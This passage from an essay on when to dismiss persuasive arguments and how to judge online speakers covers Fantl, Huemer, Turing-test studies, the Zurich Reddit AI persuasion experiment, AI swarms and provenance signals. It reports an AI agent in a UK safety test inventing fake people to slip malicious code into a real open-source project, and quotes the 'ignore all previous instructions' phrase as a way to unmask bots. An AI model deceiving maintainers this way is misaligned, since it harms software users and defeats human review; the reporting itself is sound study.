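That is a strong argument against avoiding evidence in general, but Salow allows two exceptions that are important here. He assumes that people will respond rationally to what they learn, and says that avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic if they won't. He also thinks it reasonable to keep a belief after reading a newspaper that someone chose because it contradicts that belief, since choosing papers that way usually turns up false reports. An AI system instructed to argue against the reader's view is the same kind of source. The paradox therefore doesn't rule out dismissing arguments one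 cannot judge, or dismissing speakers whose job is to disagree.

### Knowing a conclusion is false without finding the flaw

Jeremy Fantl, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, accepts the conclusion that Harman and Salow try to avoid. In his 2018 book *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, he argues that people should sometimes be closed-minded. He calls someone closed-minded towards an argument if they would not lower their confidence even after spending time on it, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw.

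Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, reduces his case to three steps. First, people can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even when they can't find a flaw in an argument against it. Second, if something they know gives them a decisive reason to act a certain way, they should act that way, just as someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should not drink from it. Third, if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident in its conclusion. So someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy should not be moved by a clever argument that he was acting under orders.

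Most of the dispute is about the first step. It is easy to accept for Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, since we can know that things move without finding the mistake in his arguments. Fantl extends it to climate change, vaccination and the existence of God. His most surprising claim is that an amateur who cannot fault an argument can sometimes keep knowledge that an expert in the same position would lose. Stoutenburg, reviewing *The Limitations of the Open Mind* for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, explains the reasoning with a coin. Two heads in a row are poor evidence that a coin is biased, because a fair coin often lands that way. Similarly, an amateur should expect to find no flaw in a clever statistical argument whether or not it is sound, so failing to find one is poor evidence that the conclusion is true. An expert's failure to find one is much better evidence.

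The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *The Limitations of the Open Mind* agrees with some of Fantl's verdicts but not with his explanation. The logician Graham Priest has argued against the law of non-contradiction, which says that no statement is both true and false. Someone who cannot fault Priest's argument can still know that the law holds, but in the reviewer's view this is because they have good reason to think that most expert logicians do find fault with the argument. Without that support, being an amateur is also a reason to doubt the belief one already holds, since a person who would easily fall for arguments against climate science would have fallen just as easily for arguments in its favour.

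The reviewer also imagines a novice and an expert who know the same thing and meet an argument that neither can find a flaw in. The expert is more surprised by this and so may lose the knowledge, while the novice keeps it even after seeing the expert change their mind. The reviewer thinks this cannot be right.

Fantl's later *Précis* answers this in a reply to another critic, Nathan Ballantyne. Fantl allows that an amateur who learns that an expert could not find the flaw may lose the knowledge as well, because the expert's failure is further evidence. But if the argument is the only evidence against the belief, he thinks the amateur may presume that an expert would see where it goes wrong. This brings him close to the reviewer's position, since the amateur is relying on an assumption about experts. It also makes the policy easier to use, because it is simpler to find out what experts think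 of an argument than whether one knows that its conclusion is false.

Fantl has less to say to people who only think they know, and who will follow his principle and ignore arguments that could have corrected them. He replies that any true conditional can be misapplied in this way. It is true that firing an empty gun is safe, even though someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty may shoot somebody. His logic is sound, but the principle is still poor advice. Shooting instructors teach people to treat every gun as loaded because people who feel sure are sometimes wrong.

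The reviewer calls the result "ostrich epistemology", a term borrowed from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Suppose a television viewer learns that a panel of historians will soon testify that George Washington was not the first American president. On Fantl's view, the testimony would destroy the viewer's knowledge. The reviewer objects that this implies the viewer should change the channel before the historians speak.

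Stoutenburg concludes that we have to choose between dogmatism and scepticism. If we really know controversial things, Fantl's principles strongly support his conclusion. If we find that conclusion implausible, we should doubt that we know such things. A listener who thinks in probabilities can avoid this choice. Someone who is 90% sure can ignore a chatbot's argument because it is weak evidence, and still listen to the historians because their arguments are strong evidence.

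Fantl also thinks it is often wrong to debate people whose conclusions one knows to be false, even with no intention of being persuaded. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, McCormick (2024) disagrees, arguing that when harmful falsehoods are spreading, we have good reason to engage with at least some of the people who believe them, to change their minds and add to what the community knows. Fantl worries that this usually means either hiding one's unwillingness to learn or putting the other person off by admitting it. Neither point has much force when the opponent is an argument-generating system, because it isn't a believer who could be won back and there is nothing wrong with walking away from it, although other people may be reading the exchange.

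### Whether laypeople should think a controversy through

Fantl's amateur is defending a belief they already hold. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer asks what ordinary people should do about a public controversy when they have yet to form a view. He compares three strategies. People can adopt the view most experts hold, which he calls credulity. They can suspend judgement, which he calls scepticism. Or they can think critically, assessing the arguments for themselves without giving a conclusion extra weight because an expert endorses it.

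He compares this to choosing between two instruments, one that is right 80% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time. Anyone who could use only one would choose the more accurate one. If the experts agree, a layperson who thinks the question through may reach the same answer and gain nothing, reach a different answer and probably be wrong, or remain undecided and probably miss a truth. If the experts disagree despite all their advantages, the layperson is unlikely to do better and should suspend judgement.

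One compromise is to use both instruments. If their errors are independent and both answers are equally likely at the start, the instruments are right 86% of the time when they agree, and the better one is right 73% of the time when they disagree. The weaker instrument should therefore change how confident one is, but never which answer one accepts. Huemer thinks even this small benefit is not worth the risk, because people tend to give their own impressions too much weight.

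His best argument involves a student who has passed a critical thinking course. The student studies ethics carefully and then tells his professor that non-cognitivism is correct, which is roughly the view that moral statements do not describe facts. Few professors would adopt the view just because this student had reached it. But if the student's critical thinking is too unreliable to persuade the professor, why should it persuade the student?

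Huemer admits that a layperson who follows his advice to defer to experts will reject that advice, because most experts on reasoning recommend critical thinking. He replies that he is writing for the experts. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, when it also helps people develop what Vaidya calls a critical identity. That is a good reason to teach people to argue, but it does not help a reader decide whether to believe a particular argument.

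Huemer makes exceptions for private decisions, on which no experts have published, and for questions that experts have not seriously tried to answer, perhaps because they are biased. The second exception is easy to abuse, because nearly every fringe theorist accuses the experts of bias and an argument-generating system can produce evidence for the accusation on request. As a safeguard, Huemer requires a layperson to have a reason to think that ordinary people are less biased than the experts, and a list of the experts' failings is not such a reason. A layperson who defers must also choose whom to defer to, which requires judging speakers.

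### Distrusting elaborate arguments

Some people use a simpler rule, which is to distrust any elaborate argument. Suppose an argument needs twenty steps, each of which has a 95% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A reader who nodded at every step should still think it more likely than not that the argument goes wrong somewhere.

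The 36% figure depends heavily on the steps being independent. The chance that all of them are true can be as high as 95% if they are either all true or all false, and as low as zero if no two can be false at once. The figure is also the chance that the argument works, and the conclusion may still be true if the argument fails, unless every step is necessary for it. If the conclusion has a 20% chance of being true when a step is false, its overall probability is about 49%.

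The rule is badly wrong when several lines of support converge on a conclusion. Suppose the same twenty statements, each independent and 95% likely to be true, form five lines of support with four steps each, and any one line is enough to establish the conclusion. Each line has an 81% chance of holding, and the chance that at least one holds is more than 99.9%. The case that smoking causes lung cancer, for instance, takes a long time to set out because it draws on studies of smokers, animal experiments and the chemistry of smoke, and this range of evidence makes it stronger.

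If the operator of an argument-generating system knows that readers distrust long arguments, the system can write short ones that merge several doubtful steps into one plausible-sounding premise and leave others unstated. A reader who gives each of three stated steps a 95% chance of being true would put the whole argument at about 86%, much higher than a longer chain of 95% steps. But readers usually judge a step's probability by how plausible it sounds, and the system is designed to make steps sound plausible. It can also fake convergence by offering five lines of support that look independent but all rest on the same fabricated study.

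The rule targets long chains of reasoning, but the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded best by supplying facts. Readers would do better to count the premises they have confirmed from a separate source, because a system cannot raise that count by changing its style.

### Whether disagreement has to be earned

People who dismiss an argument often hear that they have no right to disagree until they have engaged with it. The economist Philip Trammell has described a selection effect that weakens this complaint. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Those who are impressed stay for a second round, the rest leave, and the process repeats. How compelling an argument seems depends on its true strength plus some random error, so people may stay or leave partly by chance. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments in depth believe the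 claim, because those who were not impressed have left.

Suppose an argument has ten steps, 90% of listeners accept each one independently of the others, and people leave at the first step they reject. Out of 1,000 people, about 350 will reach the end and believe the conclusion. The other 650 will each have left over a step that 90% of people accept. The believers can truthfully say that everyone who has heard the whole argument agrees with it, and that almost everyone who has considered each sceptic's objection thinks it is wrong. But if all 1,000 had to hear every step, most would still reject the conclusion.

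This makes agreement among those who have engaged weak evidence, but it is no reason to reject the claim, since the same pattern could arise if the claim were true. Fantl reaches a similar view through different reasoning. He holds that failing to engage with an argument doesn't by itself put someone in the wrong, and that a critic has to show that the person doesn't know what they claim to know.

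A duty to engage would also be impossible to fulfil with a machine that never runs out of replies. It is more informative to consult competent people who were assigned to hear the whole case, as journal referees are. Their opinions count whether or not the first step appealed to them.

### What the policy costs

Suppose a layperson meets a hundred convincing arguments against accepted views, and the accepted view is wrong in five cases. Believing every argument would leave them with 95 false beliefs, while dismissing every argument would leave them with only five. Dismissal is clearly better, but it means rejecting five true conclusions that sounded unfamiliar, and if everybody rejects them, nobody will correct the accepted views. Scott Alexander acknowledges this drawback on Slate Star Codex and is glad that some people never learn to ignore arguments. He thinks they are more likely to become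 terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only people who can discover that something basic is wrong and make others willing to consider it.

A law student commenting under the essay describes a case in which the mainstream was wrong. While researching American eugenics, the student found that almost everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. The Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student cannot say whether Butler's Catholicism led him to the right answer or he just got lucky.

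Refusing to be moved by clever arguments and deferring to experts are different habits, though Alexander treats them as one. In *Buck v. Bell*, someone who ignored clever arguments might have sided with Butler, while someone who deferred to the experts would have supported sterilisation. The habits protect against different mistakes, because ignoring an argument leaves people with what they already believed and deferring gives them what the experts believe.

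People can also easily apply the policy only to views they dislike. Two opponents can each claim to know they are right and dismiss the other's arguments, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Fantl sometimes seems to allow both theists and atheists to do this. People can guard against this selective use by defining their policy by source and subject rather than by conclusion. For example, "I don't change my mind about drug safety because of a chatbot's argument" is a fair policy if they also ignore the chatbot when it says what they hoped to hear. A policy of ignoring arguments that a drug is dangerous only protects the belief that it is safe.

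### When to use it

Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that he should stop taking his blood pressure tablets. He has no medical training, so he would probably find a bad argument on this subject as convincing as a good one. He does not know who wrote the chatbot's instructions or what they are, so he cannot rule out that someone has set it up to persuade him. If he stops taking the tablets and the argument is wrong, he could have a stroke. He should keep taking them even if he cannot find a flaw in the argument.

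A programmer doesn't need a policy of dismissing arguments he can't answer when a chatbot argues that his own code contains a bug. He knows the subject, can run a test in a minute, and can undo any fix that doesn't work.

How sure he needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake could do. If acting on a false conclusion would do harm C and ignoring a true one would do harm L, he should act only if the probability that the conclusion is true is greater than C / (C + L). If stopping the tablets wrongly would be four times as bad as continuing them wrongly, he should be more than 80% sure before he stops. Doing nothing is not always the cautious choice. When a stranger shouts that a dam has burst upstream, even a low level of trust justifies walking uphill, because the walk takes an hour at most and ignoring a true warning could be fatal.

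The man should also decide in advance what would reopen the question. Alexander admires responsible doctors for working this way. They ignore most exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, until further studies and meta-analyses, which pool many studies' results, support the finding. Organisations do this sifting for them. The man with the tablets might reopen the question if his own doctor agreed with the chatbot or the official treatment guidelines changed. Whatever he chooses should be specific enough to recognise and something the chatbot cannot produce by itself, so a longer or better-written message from it should not count.

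## Finding out who is speaking

To judge a speaker online, a reader has to find out three separate things: whether a human or an AI is writing, whether the writer is really the person or organisation it claims to be, and on whose behalf it speaks. A press officer for a gas company is human and gives her real name, but she speaks for her employer. A chatbot on a hospital's website is a machine, but the hospital set it up and is responsible for it. If a thief takes over a friend's account and types the messages himself, the reader is right to think a human is writing but is deceived about which one.

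Credibility depends mainly on who the speaker is and whom they work for, but experimenters have mostly studied whether people can tell humans from machines, which is easier to test.

### Telling a human from an AI

People do little better than chance at guessing whether a machine wrote a short text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six earlier experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-introductions and were right 50 to 52% of the time. In other work, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

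Professional knowledge is of limited help in recognising AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 45 mental health clinicians could not tell AI advice from experts' advice, and another in which 63 university lecturers in Germany recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. If half the texts were AI-written, lecturers with those success rates would be right 61% of the time when they called a text AI, and they would wrongly accuse more than a third of the human writers.

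Some readers do far better. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a study in which five people who regularly used language models for writing judged whether 300 non-fiction articles were AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong about only one, and paraphrasing the AI articles or instructing the model to sound human did not mislead them. This is good evidence that full-length AI articles still contain recognisable patterns. But the result came from five practised readers voting together, and a forum comment is much shorter than an article.

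In a conversation, the reader can also ask questions. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and an AI at the same time, both trying to appear human, and then judges which one is the human. In the original experiments, first released in 2025, 126 students and 158 people from the survey platform Prolific played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. They later added 15-minute games with 205 new participants and a newer model, GPT-5. Some models received a "persona", an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human.

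| AI system | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators were right about GPT-4.5 with its persona just over a quarter of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so they were not choosing at random. They had an idea of how humans write, and the model matched it better than the humans did. Knowing about language models or using chatbots frequently made no consistent difference to accuracy, which seems to conflict with the result for the five expert readers. The two results may both be right, because the messages were limited to 300 characters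 and using a chatbot is not the same as having edited a great deal of its prose.

The models did much worse without a persona, but anyone who wants to deceive people can write one in a few minutes. The interrogators also had advantages that a forum reader lacks, since they knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine and could compare them side by side. But the interrogators got no feedback to learn from, and people with more practice or more at stake might do better. Jones told Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that people should be much less confident that strangers they meet online are human.

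Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a Finnish version of the test to be harder for a machine, because models see less Finnish in training and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In May 2026, 36 Finnish speakers questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and another participant. Seventeen identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. A sample this small cannot rule out that people do somewhat better than chance. More worryingly, the researchers created the persona by showing the model the description of the game that human participants received and having it write its own instructions.

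### Why the usual cues mislead

Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or other social matters in half of them. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo or a casual phrase. A model can easily produce both social conversation and casual style, because its training data contains many people talking about their daily lives and feelings, and its persona includes slang.

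In Finland, wrong answers exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points in the 58 rounds that judges decided on linguistic grounds. The judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and one pointed to a missing comma. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes another faulty rule from earlier research, the assumption that a text with personal pronouns must have a human author. People seem to remember AI writing as formal and impersonal, which is how it reads when nobody asks for another style.

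Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried this, though, and those who did may simply have been more skilled. Interrogators also did well when they picked someone as the human for not knowing something any AI would know. All these methods require a live conversation, and an operator who learns about them can prepare the model for them.

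Writers also adapt when they expect to be checked. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) compared texts by writers who had seen a warning about AI detection with texts by writers who had not. In 1,999 comparisons, judges picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. This small effect suggests that announcing a check makes it slightly less reliable.

Machines are still easier to detect in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%, so using a general-purpose model instead would have made detection less accurate.

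### Recognising a particular person

In one small study, people could not reliably recognise their friends by style. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested ten groups of three people who knew each other well. One person, the interrogator, chatted with the other two under aliases, knowing that one of them was being himself and the other was imitating him. The interrogators picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is no better than chance for a sample this size. Those who got it wrong were still 72% confident on average.

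The researchers then built an AI imitator of the paper's lead author from his autobiography, a personality test and an archive of 434,085 messages, about 39% of which he had written. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and cost about four cents per call. In 7 of 10 rounds, his friends and colleagues chose the AI over a human friend who was imitating him, and in 13 of 20 they chose the real man over the AI. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, so the study does not show how good the imitation was.

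The rules also banned the most useful questions, such as what one friend gave the other for a birthday. People can ask these in ordinary life, but a thief who has taken over an account can search its old messages for the answer, which is the case Christiano faced in his exchange with Dai. A better check uses a channel the thief doesn't control. Calling the friend on a known number takes a minute, and an impostor would need the friend's phone to pass.

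A profile picture is almost no help in identifying who is speaking. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people could not tell AI-generated portraits from photographs and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy. Scammers already use such faces on social media accounts.

### Borrowed credibility on r/changemyview

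On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to change their mind, and award a "delta" to commenters who succeed. The programmer Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, describes how a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, without telling the users or the moderators. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

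The accounts made more than a thousand comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists some of their false identities: a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit*, a second bot scanned users' profiles to make the replies to them more manipulative.

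In a draft summary, the researchers claimed that their bots' comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. That figure has circulated widely but deserves little weight, since no journal has reviewed it and the team decided not to publish. Even if the count is right, ordinary commenters are a weak comparison, because many write only a line or two, while the bots wrote a full argument every time. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which randomly assigned people to persuaders, are much better evidence that AI out-persuades humans.

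The team told the moderators about the experiment afterwards. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators disagreed and made the experiment public in late April 2025. They said people had not come to the forum to be experimented on, and pointed out that OpenAI's researchers had studied persuasion with the forum's data without involving anyone who hadn't consented.

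Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the principal investigator a warning. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quoted a later statement in which the university promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such projects. Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action.

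The invented identities made the bots more persuasive in two ways. When someone says he was assaulted and describes how he felt afterwards, readers can't check this evidence, and politeness discourages them from questioning it. A Black man who criticises Black Lives Matter gains credibility because readers don't expect that view from him and see no selfish reason for it. In both cases, readers who consider the speaker will be more persuaded than those who don't. Judging the speaker without any way to confirm identity can therefore make people easier to deceive.

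The published accounts don't compare the same argument with and without an identity, so it is unknown how much the identities contributed. A cautious reader can still treat an anonymous account's life story as an unsupported premise. The reader can set the story aside and judge the rest of the argument, unless the argument depends on the story, in which case the story needs a named person or a document to support it.

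There is some evidence for checking accounts rather than prose. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* says that Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34 accounts, hiding their posts without notice, while the other 13 got through. Spam filters generally look at behaviour such as how often an account posts and from where.

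### One operator behind many voices

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues describe what could follow if someone ran such accounts as a team. In an AI swarm, many AI personas keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, vary what they write so that it doesn't look copied, and adjust to how people respond. Earlier networks of fake accounts were easier to find because they needed a large staff or repeated the same phrases. Schroeder and colleagues mainly warn about what existing technologies could do together, and they don't measure how common swarms are.

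Swarms exploit the reasonable habit of believing something more when several people say it independently. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and five strangers each report an experience that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 2⁵ = 32, and the reader's belief should rise to 89%. If one operator wrote all five, they count as one report at most, and belief should rise to no more than 33%. The reader therefore needs to know how many separate people are speaking, and checking whether each one sounds human doesn't establish that. For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for unusual coordination between accounts.

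A small version of this happened by accident in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that an AI agent in one of its cybersecurity tests had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026), the agent invented several people to persuade a maintainer, a volunteer who looks after the software, to accept the code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

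Checking the content protected the project here, even though the speakers were fake. The reviewer could read everything the supposed contributors wanted accepted, and had the skill to judge it. Someone reading five strangers' stories about a vaccine has nothing comparable to inspect.

### Signals that cost an impostor more

Economists have a general answer to the question of which signs of identity to trust. A signal separates genuine speakers from impostors if it is worth sending for the genuine ones and not for the others. If B is what a speaker gains by being believed, the condition is

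cost to a genuine speaker < B < cost to an impostor

The difference between what a signal costs a genuine speaker and what it costs an impostor matters more than the size of either cost. A badge that anyone can buy for a monthly fee costs both the same, so it mostly shows who is willing to pay. Hoffman's signs of group membership fail in text for a similar reason, since a language model can easily produce in-jokes and slang. An impostor can also spread a cost over many messages. If a convincing account costs £20 and posts 400 comments, the disguise costs five pence per comment.

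**Account age** is the most familiar signal, and most forums and social networks display it. It proves that somebody opened the account on a certain date, but not that the same person controls it now, because people sell accounts and thieves steal them. Software can also easily wait for an account to age, and a persona created in 2024 is already two years old. A long, consistent history from before 2020 is better evidence, since an impostor would have to buy or steal the account.

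**Personal acquaintance** is much harder to fake if the two people have met and can confirm a message in person or by telephone. Everyone already uses it, and it needs no new technology. But it covers only the few hundred people someone knows, and hardly any of them will be experts on the question. A real friend may also pass on a chatbot's argument without checking it.

**Signed content** carries a cryptographic record of its origin. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program records how it made or changed a file, computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check that the record is intact. Signing with the key takes no noticeable effort, but forging the signature without it is practically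 impossible.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the content is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, and in 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got it to sign an image from another source. As of 2026, several camera makers, Google's newer Pixel phones and some large image generators attach these records, but many websites strip them from uploads, so a missing record means very little.

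In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) recommend provenance records of this kind after finding that 1,054 people could not reliably tell AI news texts from human ones. The finding is weaker than it looks because about 98% of the texts were machine-written and the models were old. The recommendation also suits pictures better than arguments, because few written arguments carry a signature and copying a paragraph into a message leaves the signature behind. For text, it is usually more practical to look for the statement on the organisation's own website, which an impostor would have to break into to fake the statement.

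**Personhood credentials** are meant to prove that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, sets out the idea. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a person who does not already have one of its credentials. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without giving a name, and websites cannot link the holder's accounts to each other. A website that allows only one account per credential makes it harder to run a swarm of fake accounts, because a thousand accounts require a thousand people's credentials.

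Such a credential doesn't verify the holder's expertise, honesty or employer, and the holder can lend or rent it to someone running a bot. The best-known similar scheme is World, which was co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman and scans people's irises. By its own count, it had verified more than ten million people by 2025, though regulators in several countries have ordered it to stop or to delete data. By the end of 2026, European Union countries must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet, which could serve a similar purpose. Most online discussion still happens without any such check.

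None of these signals shows that the verified speaker wrote the argument or believes it. A doctor can prove her name, show that she is licensed and human, and then paste in a paragraph that a drug company's chatbot wrote. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires some AI systems to be identified as AI, but operators who intend to deceive people are the least likely to comply. Readers still depend mostly on speakers' own disclosures, such as funding statements, or on journalists and courts to find out whom someone is speaking for. A confirmed name makes that search possible because it connects the argument to a person's employer, qualifications and past claims. It also means that the person has something to lose if the argument turns out to be false.

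## Judging whether the speaker deserves trust

A reader who knows who is speaking still has to decide whether to believe them. Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice should choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice knows too little about the subject to judge for herself, and has no time to learn more. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice can have good grounds for thinking one expert has better reasons than the other, even if she doesn't know what those reasons are.

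On Goldman's definition, an expert has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions correctly. The novice can't observe this directly, so she needs indirect evidence. He lists five kinds:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people able to judge experts, including degrees and professional qualifications
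- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman had human experts in mind. All five are easier to fake for an argument-generating system, or for a person who uses one.

### How a system could fake the evidence

A novice has no way to tell whether much of what an expert says is true. Goldman calls such statements esoteric. The novice can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies also suggest greater knowledge, though Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without having it. An argument-generating system can reply smoothly on every subject and always produce another rebuttal, good or bad. An honest toxicologist who debates it will sometimes have to say that she doesn't know, and she will look like the weaker expert. A novice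 should therefore not treat a machine's ability to answer every point as evidence that it is right.

Agreement among experts is only as valuable as their independence. Goldman shows this by splitting the likelihood ratio for two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim:

ratio for both = [P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y believes it | X does, true) / P(Y believes it | X does, false)]

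Suppose X believes 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. She is three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true, so her word raises a novice's belief from 20% to 43%. If Y repeats 90% of what X says, whether or not it is true, his agreement adds no evidence and the novice should stay at 43%. If Y instead examines X's reasons, and accepts 90% of her true claims but only 45% of her false ones, his agreement is twice as likely when the claim is true, and the novice's belief rises to 60%. Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For the same reason, Goldman would not side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

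In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle always holds. The principle does seem too strong when followers have chosen their leader well. If fifty engineers each compared several authorities on bridge safety and chose the same one, their choice is evidence that she is reliable, even if they now repeat everything she says.

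Asking several chatbots the same question doesn't produce fully independent answers. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a mistake that is common online can appear in all of them. Agreement among three chatbots may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

A credential is only as trustworthy as whoever awards it, and awarding bodies are easy to invent. In *When Do Sources Persuade?*, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022) made up a news site called 24hr Nation and introduced it to about 2,500 Americans in the autumn of 2020. Some participants saw a screenshot saying its editors had won an award for independent journalism. In a second survey about a week later, they read that the site met all nine standards of a rating body called Media Checkup. Others read that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award" and severely violated basic standards.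 A control group saw only the name and logo.

The awards and the rating body were also fictitious, but they changed how much people trusted the site. The bad reviews lowered trust by 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and the good ones raised it. Roughly half the effect remained after an average of six days. In a pretest, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess tried a third invented credential, popularity with members of Congress from both parties, and it worked about as well as the other two.

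People answering a survey have little reason to look up a rating body, so a careful reader may be harder to fool. Still, fooling the respondents took only two screenshots, and a language model could write a whole website for Media Checkup in minutes. A medical licence is better evidence because the reader can look it up in a register that the speaker doesn't control.

Evidence about a speaker's interests is often the easiest for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies funded by nonprofits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may be because companies fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Even so, a reader should discount a company's praise for its own drug and take its criticism very seriously.

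The operator who writes a chatbot's instructions has interests, and the reader usually can't see the interests or the instructions. The chatbot itself has no shares or salary, which may be one reason people think of AI as objective.

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. She can't mark an expert's past answers in a field she doesn't know, but he points out that many claims become easy to check with time. Today, it takes an astronomer to say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things probably knows something that other people don't.

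An operator can fake a good record by hiding the failures. With 1,024 accounts, a system can cover every possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and exactly one account will get all ten right. Anyone who sees only that account will think it has foresight. An operator could also have a system give accurate answers for months on matters people can check, so that they later believe it about something they can't check. A chatbot's good record may mean little once its operator has changed the model or its instructions. The best record is kept by someone other than the speaker and includes every prediction, right or wrong, dated before the outcome was known.

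Even with human experts, a novice needs some knowledge of a field to use this evidence, such as which journals have real referees and which societies give awards to anyone who pays.

### Leaving the page in order to judge it

Professional fact-checkers get that knowledge by *lateral reading*, which means leaving a web page almost at once to find out what others say about its publisher. The procedure is short:

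1. Look at the page just long enough to see who published it.
2. Open new tabs and search for the publisher.
3. Read through the search results before clicking on any, and pick sources you already know something about.
4. Decide whether the original page is worth reading.

For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites and look up social and political questions. The historians and students often trusted features that any web designer can add, such as an official look. The fact-checkers left the page to search elsewhere, and Wineburg and McGrew found their strategies quick and effective. Some of the historians and students also left the page but searched badly, for instance by clicking on the highest-ranked result without understanding that website owners compete to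 influence the ranking.

The American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller group that broke away from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, in 2002 over the Academy's support for adoption by same-sex couples. The College's name and website suggest that it is the main body. A reader could study the website for an hour without realising that it isn't, but could find out within a minute by searching for the College's name.

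Historians are trained to question sources, so their poor results are surprising. They may have been unfamiliar with the websites rather than bad at judging sources in general. McGrew's *Internet or Archive?*, a later study involving a contentious historical claim, found that both historians and fact-checkers had efficient ways of finding reliable information. The original comparison included only ten fact-checkers, all professionals, so it can't show how much an ordinary reader would gain by copying them.

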